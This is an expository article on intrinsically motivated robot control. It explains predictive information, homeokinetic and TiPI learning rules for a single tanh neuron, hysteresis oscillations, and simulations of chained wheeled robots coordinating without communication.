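# Maximizing predictive information in robots: agent-like behavior without a task goal

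## The sensorimotor loop and predictive information

Predictive information is a measure from information theory of how much a signal's past reveals about its future. Since the late 2000s, a small group of mathematicians and roboticists, several of them at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, have used it to control robots. Their rule keeps adjusting a robot's controller so that the predictive information in its sensor readings tends to rise. They then watch what the robot does without giving it a place to reach or a movement to perform.

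The resulting behavior can look purposeful. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) simulated a flexible ring of jointed segments on a flat floor. The ring starts to roll, climbs over an obstacle, runs into a wall and rolls back the other way. The program contains no instructions about walls, obstacles or travel. Each joint has its own controller, whose only input is the measured position of that joint. The ring stops when the researchers switch off the rule that adjusts the controllers, and moves off again when they switch it back on.

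An observer would naturally say that the ring wants to get somewhere. To decide whether that description is wrong, and what should replace it if it is, we need to know exactly what quantity the rule increases. That quantity is a property of the whole loop of robot and surroundings, not of the program alone.

### World, sensors, controller, action

Roboticists call this circuit the sensorimotor loop. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, draw it as a causal graph. The state of the world, W, produces the sensor reading S, possibly with some randomness. The controller turns S into an action A, a set of motor commands. The action and the current state of the world produce the next state, W′, which produces the next reading, S′. The cycle repeats at each discrete time step.

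"World" here includes the robot's own body, because a motor command doesn't fully determine how the body moves. A command to one of the ring's joints sets a target position, but gravity, an obstacle or the pull of the other joints can keep the joint from reaching it. The sensor measures the joint's actual position, so the next reading depends on the command and also on the strength of the motors, the weight of the segments and the shape of the ground.

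Each arrow in the graph is a conditional probability. The policy α(a|s) gives the probability of action a when the reading is s, β(w′|w,a) describes how the world changes, and γ(s|w) describes how the world produces readings. Only the policy can be adjusted. In the full graph the controller also has a memory, but Zahedi and colleagues drop it for simplicity, so each action depends only on the current reading. Earlier readings still have some indirect effect because they have shaped the policy.

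The robot has no access to W, and hence none to β or γ. What it can record is which reading followed which combination of reading and command. From these records it builds a forward model, δ(s′|s,a), a learned predictor of the next reading. The joint distribution of two consecutive readings then follows from quantities available inside the robot:

p(s,s′) = p(s) Σₐ α(a|s) δ(s′|s,a)

Martius and colleagues use a version for continuous readings. Their controller is a function K, so that a = K(s), and their forward model is a function φ, so that the next reading is φ(s,a) plus a prediction error. Substituting the first into the second gives φ(s,K(s)), which predicts the next reading from the current one alone. Changing K also changes the process that generates the readings, so a rule that alters the controller can raise their predictive information, which a passive observer could only measure.

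### Entropy and mutual information

The definition of predictive information rests on three standard notions, which Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, set out for sequences of symbols. The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands on one side 70 per cent of the time has about 0.88 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. A variable with only one possible value has zero entropy. The entropy of a variable with n possible values is at most log₂ n, which it reaches only when all the values are equally likely. For example, a variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits.

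Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already has the value of Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y by the same amount. It can be zero because X and Y are independent, so that knowing Y doesn't help in guessing X, or because one of them has no entropy, so that there is no uncertainty about it to reduce.

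### From the whole past to one step

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), defined predictive information, PI for short, as the mutual information between the past and the future of a time series. Cut the series at the present moment, and

PI = I(future; past) = H(future) − H(future|past)

Predictive information had earlier names. Grassberger called it "effective measure complexity" in 1986, and Crutchfield and Young called it "excess entropy" in 1989. Both names are still in use.

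Bialek and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that would not be high for data that are merely random. A long record of coin flips takes a long description, but the process that produces it is very simple. Its predictive information is zero because past flips have no bearing on later ones. They also valued the measure's generality, since predictive information is a property of the data and its definition refers to no particular class of models. The same formula therefore applies to a wheeled cart and to a humanoid, although each robot still needs some model of its readings to estimate the value.

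No robot can sample its entire past and future, however. Zahedi and colleagues therefore use the mutual information between two consecutive readings, the one-step PI:

I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

The two quantities are equal when the series is a Markov process, meaning that the next reading depends only on the current one. Robot sensor readings seldom have this property. For instance, it takes two successive joint angles to show which way a joint is swinging. Zahedi and colleagues concede that the one-step value will therefore not come close to the full one, but they point to earlier experiments in which it worked well enough. Martius and colleagues use the one-step formula to define the quantity their rule is meant to increase.

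One-step PI can be zero even when the full predictive information is not. Crutchfield and Feldman study a source that repeatedly emits two fair coin flips and then a third symbol, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Its full predictive information is 2 bits, but any two neighbouring symbols, taken alone, are independent, so the one-step PI is zero. A rule that increases one-step PI would treat this source as noise. When roboticists write that a robot maximizes predictive information, they nearly always mean the one-step quantity or a close relative of it, so what holds for the full quantity may not apply.

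### Variety and predictability

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call the two terms of the one-step formula diversity and compliance. The first term, H(S′), is largest when the robot passes through all sensor states equally often, and it is low for a robot that lies still. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the next sensor reading that remains when the current one is known, so predictive information is higher when actions have predictable consequences. "Compliance" refers to the body and the surroundings, because a movement that works against them tends to end in readings that the robot cannot predict.

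Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, explain why predictive information is low when a robot's sensor readings are constant or noisy. Constant readings leave nothing to predict, and when readings vary a great deal but without structure, past readings don't help predict future ones.

A small calculation shows both effects. Suppose someone records three long runs from a sensor with four possible states, numbered 1 to 4. For each run, they count how often each state occurs and how often each pair of consecutive states occurs. In the first run, the reading stays at 3. In the second, each reading is an independent roll of a fair four-sided die. In the third, the readings repeatedly cycle through 1, 2, 3, 4.

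| Sequence | Entropy of the next reading | Entropy left, given the current reading | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reading | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Independent random readings | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Regular cycle through all four states | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The constant and random sequences both score zero, even though the first is perfectly predictable and the second is as varied as four states allow. The cycle scores 2 bits, because it spends a quarter of the run in each state, which gives the full 2 bits of variety, and each state has only one possible successor, which leaves no uncertainty to subtract. Crutchfield and Feldman show that any sequence of period p has an excess entropy of log₂ p, so the cycle's full predictive information is also 2 bits. The past provides the phase, which is the sequence's current place in the cycle.

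A sensor that alternates between states 1 and 2 is as predictable as one that follows the full four-state cycle but has half the variety, so its one-step PI is 1 bit. If the four-state cycle has a 10% chance of sticking at each step, the variety stays at 2 bits, but the next state is uncertain by about 0.47 bits, and the one-step PI falls to about 1.53 bits.

It matters that each count comes from a single run, because pooling runs would give a motionless robot the same PI as a cycling one. If a robot starts each run in one of the four states at random and then never moves, its one-step PI is zero within any single run. Across many pooled runs, however, all four states are equally common and each perfectly predicts the next reading, so the pooled value is 2 bits.

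Two bits is also the most predictive information that any sequence over four states can have, and a clock reaches it. Martius and colleagues expect a robot that maximizes PI to show a high variety of behavior without becoming chaotic or purely random, and Scheunemann and colleagues write of rich exploratory behavior. The definition alone does not guarantee this. Variety that comes from noise reduces predictability, but a regular cycle through all four states is both as varied and as predictable as possible, and nothing in the formula rewards novelty or a change of routine. If a real robot does not settle into such a cycle, the reason must lie in its body and surroundings and in the way the rule adjusts the controller.

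The order of the cycle makes no difference either. A run that repeats 1, 3, 2, 4 scores the same 2 bits, because mutual information depends on how often states occur and follow one another, not on what they stand for. Scheunemann and colleagues make freedom from semantics a defining feature of the family of measures that includes PI, meaning that a robot can compute them without being told which channel is a joint angle and which a temperature. No term in the formula could stand for "forward" or "away from the wall". With continuous sensors, integrals replace the sums. The separate entropies can then be negative, but the mutual information cannot, and it is the same whether the angles are in degrees or radians.

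### What the researchers mean by "goal-free"

Martius and colleagues call their method "goal-free exploration" and stress that their robots have no externally defined goal. This means the robots have no task goal (an outcome specified in advance that their behavior is supposed to bring about) and no external reward (a score for success at some task).

Zahedi and colleagues (2013) distinguish external from intrinsic rewards more precisely. An external reward function depends on the task and may use any variable, including facts about the world that the robot's sensors do not pick up. An intrinsic reward function must not depend on a task and may use only the sensor, controller and motor signals. A score for metres travelled, measured by an overhead camera, is external on both counts. One-step PI meets both conditions for an intrinsic reward.

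In their 2009 paper, Zahedi and colleagues calculate directly how a small change in the policy would alter predictive information (PI), and they change the policy in the direction that raises it. They stress that they do not use PI as a reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which would try out actions and strengthen those that scored highly. They place this kind of adaptation before any task learning and compare it to the babbling movements by which infants find out what their bodies can do. Martius and colleagues avoid the word "learning" and speak of "exploration dynamics" instead, because "actually nothing is learnt". The controller keeps changing, and the robot never arrives at a final behavior that the process was supposed to produce.

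These papers use the word "goal" somewhat inconsistently. The paper that speaks of goal-free exploration also calls one-step PI an objective function, and its discussion opens by asking whether a robot can develop skills with gaining information as its "sole objective". Scheunemann and colleagues, whose robot runs on the same principle, write that such a robot can redirect itself in light of "a goal that is at least aligned with its own agency". The mathematics need not conflict, since all agree that the rule increases a definite quantity defined without reference to a task, but they have not agreed on whether to call that quantity a goal.

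## One neuron and one motor: how the learning rules work

An ideal clock has the highest predictive information possible for its number of states, so the formula alone does not explain why the robots are so restless. The explanation must lie in their bodies or in the rule that adjusts their controllers. A single artificial neuron driving a single motor has hardly any body, so its behavior shows what the rule contributes. *From Fixed-Point Flows to Hysteresis Oscillators* (Der and Martius, 2011) studies a one-dimensional world to find features that do not depend on any particular robot.

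Roboticists have used two such rules. One increases predictive information. The other is about a decade older and came from the biological idea that living bodies regulate themselves. For a single neuron, the two rules are almost the same.

### From homeostasis to homeokinesis

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and acidity within narrow limits. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, later built a machine on the same principle, the homeostat, which changed its own internal settings until disturbances no longer unbalanced it. *Self-Organisation of Internal Models in Autonomous Robots* (Smith Bize, 2015) recounts this history and an objection that the psychologist Robert White raised in 1959, that homeostasis does not explain how coherent behavior arises. Animals still play and explore when all their needs are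 met.

In 1999, Ralf Der of the University of Leipzig and two colleagues proposed a counterpart for robots, which they called homeokinesis. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) traces the word to the physics of self-organizing systems. In *Homeokinesis*, a short statement of the idea, Der calls the principle "completely unspecific" but says it produces "seemingly goal-oriented behaviors".

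Der's robots keep their prediction error small, much as a body regulates its blood pressure. This error is the gap between a forward model's prediction and the next sensor reading. *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity* (Der and Liebscher, 2002) tested the simplest version of this idea on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The robot drove forward at a fixed speed, and one neuron set how sharply it turned. The forward model was very crude and always predicted that the sensor readings would stay the same. The learning rule changed the neuron's connections to reduce the squared prediction error.

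This was enough to produce recognizable skills. When the researchers repeatedly started the robot at a suitable angle to a wall, it learned to follow the wall, because driving parallel to it keeps the infrared readings nearly constant. When they held a table-tennis ball in front of it for a while, it learned within about 40 steps to keep the ball between its front sensors, and it still did this with one front sensor damaged.

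But the researchers had supplied the forward speed. Without it, the easiest way to make the readings predictable is to stand still, which Der and Liebscher call the "do nothing" solution. Der and Martius (2011), in *A General Approach to Self-Organization*, trace this to the objective itself. A controller that minimizes the future effects of unpredictable disturbances damps them, which gives the robot no drive to explore. A motionless robot also has zero predictive information, because its readings never vary.

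### The time-loop error

Der removed the do-nothing solution by running the prediction backward. Suppose the robot's sensor reading goes from s to s′. The new rule measures how well the model can reconstruct s from s′, rather than how well it predicts s′ from s. Der and Liebscher call one step forward through the real world followed by one step back through the model a time loop. The squared difference between s and its reconstruction is the time-loop error.

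To see why the direction matters, write the forward prediction as ψ(s), so that

s′ = ψ(s) + ξ

where ξ is the prediction error. Now look for the shifted starting point s + v from which the model would have predicted s′ exactly:

ψ(s + v) = s′

For a small shift, ψ(s + v) is approximately ψ(s) + Lv, where L is the slope of ψ at s. This slope is the sensitivity of the loop. With L = 2, a small change in the current reading produces a change twice as large in the next one, and with L = 0.5 it produces one half as large. Comparing the two equations gives Lv = ξ, so v = ξ/L, and the time-loop error is

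E = v² = ξ²/L²

The numerator still rewards predictability. The new denominator penalizes a loop that damps its own fluctuations. Suppose the prediction error is 0.01. If L is 0.1, the reconstruction misses the true starting point by 0.1, because a strongly damped loop sends quite different starting points to nearly the same next reading. If L is 2, it misses by only 0.005. Standing still is therefore no longer an easy way to keep E small, provided there is some prediction error. If ξ were exactly zero, E would be zero at every sensitivity and the rule would do nothing, but real sensors and wheels always add a little noise.

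According to Le Goff and colleagues, a robot that maximized only predictability would remain still, and one that maximized only sensitivity would behave chaotically. They use a homeokinetic controller to test robot bodies designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The controller gets a new body moving in a single trial, without a long training phase, so they can quickly estimate whether the body can move around at all.

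Der and Liebscher illustrate the effect with the simplest possible loop, s′ = Cs + ξ, where the reading s is the robot's velocity and C is the strength of the feedback. Here L = C, so E = ξ²/C². Moving C a small amount down the slope of E gives

ΔC = 2εξ²/C³

where ε is the update rate. For positive C this is always positive, so C can only grow. While C is below 1, every small disturbance of the velocity dies away and the robot stays at rest. Once C passes 1, disturbances grow and the robot drives off. Nothing in the rule distinguishes forward from backward, and the noise decides which it will be. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

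A more complicated body can start moving in the same way. Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, placed a simulated four-legged robot inside three square barriers of increasing height, with feedback too weak to move its legs. The robot lay still for a while, until the rule had slowly strengthened the feedback enough to move the legs, at first more or less randomly. About an hour later, the robot had crossed two barriers and was working its way over the third. Der points out that the robot has no aim of crossing any barrier and often turns back.

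### Predictive information in a linear loop

Predictive information pushes the linear loop the same way. Call the slope L again, so that s′ = Ls + ξ, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ². If L lies between −1 and 1, the readings settle into a steady spread with some variance V. Each step multiplies the old variance by L² and adds the variance of the noise, so V = L²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − L²)

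The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. The next reading has variance V for someone who does not know the current one and variance σ² for someone who does. The constants cancel, and

PI = ½ ln V − ½ ln σ² = −½ ln(1 − L²)

The natural logarithm gives the predictive information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The predictive information is 0.14 nats at L = 0.5, 0.83 at L = 0.9, and 1.96 at L = 0.99. At L = 1 it is infinite, because disturbances never fade and the spread of the readings grows without limit while the uncertainty about the next step stays the same. The noise level cancels out of the formula, so a loop with weak noise and a loop with strong noise have the same predictive information if their slopes are equal.

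The slope of this curve is L/(1 − L²), or 0.67 at L = 0.5 and about 50 at L = 0.99. A learning rule that follows the slope upward therefore increases L faster as the loop nears instability. *Information-driven self-organization* (Ay, Bernigau and colleagues, 2011) derives exact results and learning rules for linear loops with any number of sensors. In a two-dimensional example built to imitate a body with a natural rhythm, maximizing predictive information amplified that rhythm. Nothing in a purely linear loop limits this growth, so the rule eventually makes the loop diverge, as Martius and colleagues note, and beyond that point the predictive information no longer exists.

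### A neuron with two resting states

Real motors have a top speed, and a standard artificial neuron has a similar limit built in. Its output is

a = tanh(Cs + h)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. It rises steeply around zero and flattens out at both ends. C is the strength of the connection from sensor to neuron, and h is a bias, which shifts the output up or down whatever the reading. In the idealized loop of Martius and colleagues, the next reading is the motor command plus noise:

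s′ = tanh(Cs + h) + ξ

In Der and Liebscher's robots, the command a is the target speed, s is the speed measured by the wheel counters, and the noise comes from slip and friction. Positive readings mean forward motion and negative readings mean backward motion.

Take h = 0 and ignore the noise for a moment. If C is between 0 and 1, the speed always decays to zero. If C is greater than 1, zero becomes unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and two new resting states appear on either side of it. At C = 1.2 they lie at s = 0.66 and s = −0.66. The robot moves steadily forward or steadily backward, and with fixed parameters and little noise it goes on doing so indefinitely. (A negative C would make the command change sign at every step. Smith Bize leaves this case out because it mainly makes a robot shake.)

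The sensitivity now depends on the state as well as on the parameters:

L = C(1 − a²)

The sensitivity L is close to C when the output is near zero, and close to zero near full speed in either direction, because tanh is nearly flat there. At C = 1.2, L is 1.2 at the unstable middle point and 0.68 in each resting state.

Martius and colleagues picture the neuron as a ball in a landscape with two wells, one for each state. When the bias h is zero, the wells are equally deep. A negative h makes the forward well shallower and the backward well deeper. If h falls far enough, the forward well vanishes and the ball rolls into the backward one. The ball returns only when h rises well above zero, because the backward well still exists at h = 0. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A household thermostat also has it, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher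 one.

### Predictive information over two steps

Calculating this neuron's predictive information in the usual way would require waiting until it had visited both states often enough to give stable statistics. Martius and colleagues instead use time-local predictive information (TiPI), which measures one-step predictive information within a short moving window, given the reading at the start of the window. With a window of one step, the TiPI is always zero because the current reading is fixed and so can't carry information. The shortest useful window therefore has two steps.

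Fix the starting reading and let the neuron run. After one step, the reading differs from its prediction by an error ξ₁. The loop passes this deviation on, multiplied by L, and the second step adds an error of its own. After two steps, the total deviation from what the model would have predicted at the start is

Lξ₁ + ξ₂

If the errors are small, independent and of variance σ², this sum has variance (1 + L²)σ². Someone who also knows the intermediate reading knows ξ₁, and is left with only the variance σ² of ξ₂. Half the logarithm of the ratio is the TiPI:

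TiPI = ½ ln(1 + L²)

This is 0.11 nats at L = 0.5 and 0.30 at L = 0.9. At L = 1 it is only 0.35, although the predictive information of the linear loop is infinite there. A longer window adds terms. For a linear loop, a window of four steps gives ½ ln(1 + L² + L⁴ + L⁶), and the value rises toward −½ ln(1 − L²) as the window grows, provided L is between −1 and 1.

The learning rule changes C and h in the direction that raises the TiPI. From L = C(1 − a²), the effect of each parameter on the sensitivity, with the current reading s taken as given, is

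∂L/∂h = −2aL

∂L/∂C = L(1/C − 2sa)

and the TiPI changes by L/(1 + L²) for each unit of change in L. Multiplying these together gives the updates that Martius and colleagues report:

ΔC = εγ(1/(2C) − sa)

Δh = −εγa

with γ = 2L²/(1 + L²)

The bias h always moves against the current output, falling while the robot drives forward and rising while it drives backward. The connection C grows when the product of the sensor reading s and the motor command a is small, and shrinks when it is large. The term −sa is called anti-Hebbian because it weakens the connection in proportion to the product of its input and output, the reverse of a Hebbian change. This term keeps the neuron away from the flat ends of tanh, where the motor would stop responding to the sensor.

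These updates push only toward greater sensitivity, and no term in them works to improve prediction. The derivation treats the noise as independent of C and h, so the gradient of the TiPI's uncertainty term is zero. Martius and colleagues make the same simplification for their larger robots, arguing that such simple controllers tend to produce well-predictable behavior anyway. In the single neuron, the shape of tanh keeps the sensitivity from growing without limit.

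### Why the two rules agree

For a given prediction error, the time-loop error ξ²/L² falls whenever L² rises, and the TiPI, ½ ln(1 + L²), rises whenever L² does. Each therefore depends on C and h only through L², and the steepest way to lower the first is also the steepest way to raise the second. Working out the homeokinetic updates from E gives

ΔC = ε(4ξ²/L²)(1/(2C) − sa)

Δh = −ε(4ξ²/L²)a

The homeokinetic updates differ from the TiPI updates only in the factor in front. Martius and colleagues state this agreement, and Smith Bize's version of the homeokinetic rule has the same proportions. The rule that Der and Liebscher print lacks a factor of 2 in the update for h, so the bias moves half as fast relative to C, though in the same direction. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had already come close to this result in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008).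 They found that for a linear or linearized loop, the value of the mutual information affects only the learning rate, while the structure of the rule depends only on the dynamics. With several sensors and motors, the two rules no longer agree, and homeokinesis requires matrix inversions that the TiPI rule avoids.

The TiPI factor γ, which sets the learning speed, does not contain the prediction error, so the neuron keeps adapting even as the noise approaches zero. γ is close to 1 when L is close to 1, but only about 0.02 when L is 0.1, so a neuron stuck at a flat end of tanh changes very slowly. The homeokinetic factor instead grows as L falls. It is a hundred times as large at L = 0.1 as at L = 1, and in practice programmers have to limit it.

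The rule's speed also grows with the square of the prediction error, so an error ten times the usual size makes the rule a hundred times as fast. Der and Liebscher saw the effect on their robots. On open floor, the Khepera drove forward for a while, reversed, drove back and reversed again. When it hit an obstacle, its wheels no longer turned at the speed the neuron had commanded, so the prediction error grew and the robot reversed almost immediately. The same happened with a Pioneer, a larger wheeled robot. Der and Liebscher remark that an uninformed observer would say the robot feels obstacles through its wheels.

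### Once around the cycle

If h stays at 0 and only C adapts, C grows from a small positive starting value because s and a are close to zero and the term 1/(2C) dominates. After C passes 1, the neuron moves into one of its two resting states, and the product sa starts to slow the growth of C. In a resting state without noise, the command equals the reading, so C stops changing when s² = 1/(2C). Combining this with s = tanh(Cs) gives C ≈ 1.19 and s ≈ ±0.65, which Smith Bize also reports.

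The rule is supposed to raise sensitivity, but by the time it stops, sensitivity has fallen. It is exactly 1 at C = 1 and s = 0, and only 0.69 once C reaches 1.19 and the neuron has settled into one of the outer states. The rule overshoots because it calculates the effect of changing C while holding the reading at its present value. At that reading, a larger C does raise L, but the reading then moves outward to where tanh is flatter, which lowers L by more than the larger C raised it.

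We now let h adapt as well and fix C at 1.2 to keep the numbers simple. The neuron starts in the forward state with h = 0. Because its output is positive, h falls. The forward well becomes shallower, the reading drops from 0.66 toward zero, and the sensitivity rises, as the rule requires. The forward state disappears when L reaches 1, because the loop then stops damping small disturbances. Setting 1.2(1 − a²) = 1 gives a ≈ 0.41, which corresponds to a bias of h = artanh(a) − 1.2a ≈ −0.056.

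Once h passes this value, only the backward state remains, and the reading falls to about −0.73. The output is now negative, so the same rule raises the bias h. The backward state still exists when h passes zero, but it disappears at +0.056, and the neuron jumps forward again.

| Stage (C = 1.2, slow adaptation) | h | s | L | TiPI in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward state, no bias | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
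| Forward state about to vanish | −0.056 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Just after the jump | −0.056 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Backward state, no bias | 0 | −0.66 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Backward state about to vanish | 0.056 | −0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Just after the jump back | 0.056 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

With an update rate of 0.001, h changes by roughly 0.0004 per step, so each half of the cycle takes several hundred steps. Martius and colleagues call this a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. In their simulation, the TiPI climbs steadily while the neuron is in one state and drops when the neuron jumps to the other. When they let C adapt too, C rises and then fluctuates around an average of about 1.2, so the oscillation does not depend on choosing that value by hand.

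Under these update equations, the neuron cannot settle anywhere. For h to stop changing, the output a must be zero. But when a is zero, the update for C is εγ/(2C), which is positive, so C keeps growing until zero output becomes unstable and the slightest noise pushes the neuron into one of the outer states. Since a is not zero there, h starts to change again. The only exception is a neuron with C = 0, whose output does not depend on its sensor.

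The learning rule causes all of the switching. With C and h frozen, the neuron would stay in its current state. Its output depends only on the current reading, and it has no memory or timer, but the bias roughly tracks how long the robot has been moving in one direction. Martius and colleagues use the same two updates in each joint of the rolling ring.

The record in h also lets the robot turn back at a wall without the increase in speed that homeokinesis provides. Suppose the robot has been driving forward long enough for h to reach −0.03 when it hits a wall and the wheel stops. The reading drops to 0, so the next command is tanh(−0.03), which is slightly negative, and the feedback then carries the robot into the backward state. If it had hit the wall earlier, while h was still positive, the command would have stayed weakly forward, and the robot would have kept pressing against the wall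 until noise pushed it into the backward state. The calculation doesn't include walls, and a collision only makes the robot reverse earlier than it would have anyway.

When the noise is small, the neuron would have a higher average TiPI if it did not oscillate. Averaged over a slow cycle at C = 1.2, its TiPI is about 0.19 nats. With its parameters frozen at C = 1 and h = 0, it would hover around zero with a sensitivity close to 1, and its TiPI would stay at nearly 0.35 nats. The learning rule raises the TiPI with each small adjustment, but each jump erases the gain. "Maximizing" therefore describes only the direction of the adjustments.

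### Long and short windows

Before TiPI, the same group had studied the neuron without a bias and measured its predictive information over very long stretches of time. In that setting C does converge, to a value slightly above 1 that they call the effective bifurcation point. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states, and in a noise-free neuron it happens at exactly C = 1. With noise, the two wells just above that value are so shallow that the neuron drifts between them as if they were one. At a somewhat higher C, the effective bifurcation point, the wells are distinct enough to hold the neuron for a while, so it has two recognizable states, but noise can still push it from one to the other.

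It makes sense that predictive information is highest around there. In a long record that covers both states equally, the current reading shows which state the neuron is in, and because the neuron usually stays there for the next step, this alone provides close to 1 bit. Below the effective bifurcation point, there are no distinct states. Far above it, the sensitivity within each state is low, and the neuron switches so rarely that a record of any practical length contains only one state and loses that bit, as happens with the motionless robot when its runs are not pooled.

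A rule that used a long enough window would similarly bring the bias h to zero and keep it there, because the predictive information is highest when the wells are equally deep. If h is not zero, the wells differ in depth and the neuron spends more time in the deeper one. Its state then has less entropy, like a coin that favors one side, so there is less to predict from the past.

Inside a short window, the neuron is almost always in a single well, so the other well doesn't affect the calculation and the only way to gain predictive information is to make the present well shallower. Once the neuron has crossed over, the same calculation applies to the new well and pushes h back the other way. The formula for one-step predictive information is the same whether h converges or oscillates. Which of the two happens depends on the length of the window relative to the average time that noise needs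 to carry the neuron across.

That time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between the wells, and Martius and colleagues point out that it can exceed the time scale of a robot's behavior by orders of magnitude. A robot that waited for the long-run statistics would move in one direction for nearly all of its operating time. With the two-step window, it can update C and h at every step from its latest readings.

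## Chains of wheeled robots that coordinate without communicating

In two studies from 2008, researchers measured the predictive information of robots whose controller parameters were set by hand and not changed by a learning rule. They let each robot drive and calculated the one-step PI from long recordings of its sensor readings. *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, which also presents the learning rule mentioned in the previous section, reports such measurements for a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. The robot's PI was highest when it both explored the arena and was sensitive to its surroundings.

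Der, Güttler and Ay (2008), in *Predictive information and emergent cooperativity in a chain of mobile robots*, joined five two-wheeled robots into a chain. Each wheel had its own neuron, like the one in the previous section but without a bias, so the only parameter was the feedback strength C. They ran a series of experiments at each value of C and found that the PI was high where the robots also moved together well. It peaked at the effective bifurcation point, with C slightly above 1, where a wheel keeps turning in the direction it started but a push from outside can still reverse it.

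A chain makes no progress if its robots pull against each other, which helps to explain why the best setting of C is just above 1. Say four robots are driving backward while the fifth robot's wheels still turn forward, slowed to 0.2 of full speed. With C = 1.1, the fifth robot's neurons output a speed command of only about 0.22, and the other robots can easily drag its wheels along. With C = 5, the command is 0.76, and the wheels keep pushing hard the wrong way. With C below 1, the other robots could also drag the wheels along, but no robot's wheels would keep turning by themselves.

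The researchers chose the settings in these measurements, so the results show only that predictive information and useful movement peak together. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi and colleagues then studied what happens when a learning rule raises the predictive information of each controller separately.

### Six configurations

The simulations include a single robot, a chain of three and a chain of five. Each robot is a copy of the small Khepera, ten centimetres across, with two wheels that can turn at different speeds. The hinges between neighbouring robots bend about 50 degrees to either side. The arena is an empty square, eight metres on a side.

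In three of the configurations, each wheel has its own controller. In the other three, a single controller drives both of a robot's wheels. A controller's only input is the actual speed of each wheel it drives, and its only output is a target speed for each. The controllers exchange no signals, so the robots affect each other only by pushing and pulling through the hinges.

The researchers divided the range of speeds into four equal bins: fast backward, slow backward, slow forward and fast forward. A controller for one wheel is a 4 × 4 table that gives the probability of each command for each reading. A controller for a whole robot covers 16 combinations of wheel speeds, so its table is 16 × 16. The PI is at most 2 bits for a wheel controller and 4 bits for a robot controller.

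Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 bins. They rejected three bins because these amounted to little more than forward, stop and backward, and they found that the robots coordinated less well with more than eight. The rule doesn't refer to coordination, but the researchers looked at coordination when they compared bin numbers.

### How the rule changes a policy

The controllers update ten times per second. At each update, the rule first adjusts p(s), the share of time the wheel has spent in each speed bin so far. It then adjusts the forward model, δ(s′|s,a), which is the fraction of times so far that reading s′ came next after the controller gave command a at reading s. Each pair of reading and command has its own counter, so the estimates for a rare pair still change quickly when it occurs.

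These two tables and the policy α(a|s) are enough to calculate the PI. The last step changes the policy in the direction that raises it. After n updates, the change is

Δα(a|s) = [1/(n+1)] α(a|s) [F(s,a) − F̄(s)]

where F(s,a) is a score for giving command a at reading s, and F̄(s) is the average score of all commands at that reading, weighted by how often the policy uses them. The score is

F(s,a) = p(s) Σ δ(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s)/p(s′)]

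with the sum running over all possible next readings s′. The fraction compares how often s′ follows the current reading with how often it occurs overall. A command therefore scores well if it leads to readings that are typical of what comes after s and less common otherwise.

Suppose the policy uses two commands equally often after a given reading. Command A always leads to slow forward, and command B leads to each of the four speeds equally often. Slow forward then follows this reading 62.5% of the time, and each other speed follows it 12.5% of the time. If all four speeds are equally common overall, A scores 0.33 and B scores −0.10. The average is 0.11, so the rule raises the probability of A, whose result is predictable, and lowers that of B. But if A also led to slow forward from every other reading, slow forward would become common overall, and A's advantage would shrink.

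The factor α(a|s) comes from the natural gradient method. An ordinary gradient measures the size of a policy change by the change in the raw probabilities. The natural gradient measures it by how much the new distribution differs from the old one, so a step from 1% to 2% counts as larger than a step from 50% to 51%. Evolutionary game theorists call the same formula the replicator equation and use it for a population in which a type spreads when it does better than average.

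At the start, every command is equally likely and the forward model predicts all next speeds with equal probability. All scores are then zero, so the wheels turn at random until the model has learned some regularities. The step size 1/(n+1) shrinks during the run, and the policy settles, unlike the restless neuron of the previous section, which never reaches a final setting.

Like the neuron's rule, this one relies on a simplification. The calculation treats p(s) as fixed, although changing the policy also changes how often each speed occurs. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that each step raises the robot's actual PI, so the researchers had to check this by experiment. The PI rose in all six configurations.

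### Measuring coordination by distance covered

Zahedi and colleagues compared the behavior using coverage entropy, a measure Der, Güttler and Ay had used earlier. They divided the arena into 400 square patches, counted how often the middle robot was in each patch, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if the robot stays in one patch and 8.64 bits if it spends equal time in all of them.

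This measures coordination indirectly. It works for a chain because the chain travels only when most of its robots push the same way. When they push against each other, they jitter on the spot. The measure would underrate a well-coordinated chain that drove in tight circles, and for a single robot it measures only exploration.

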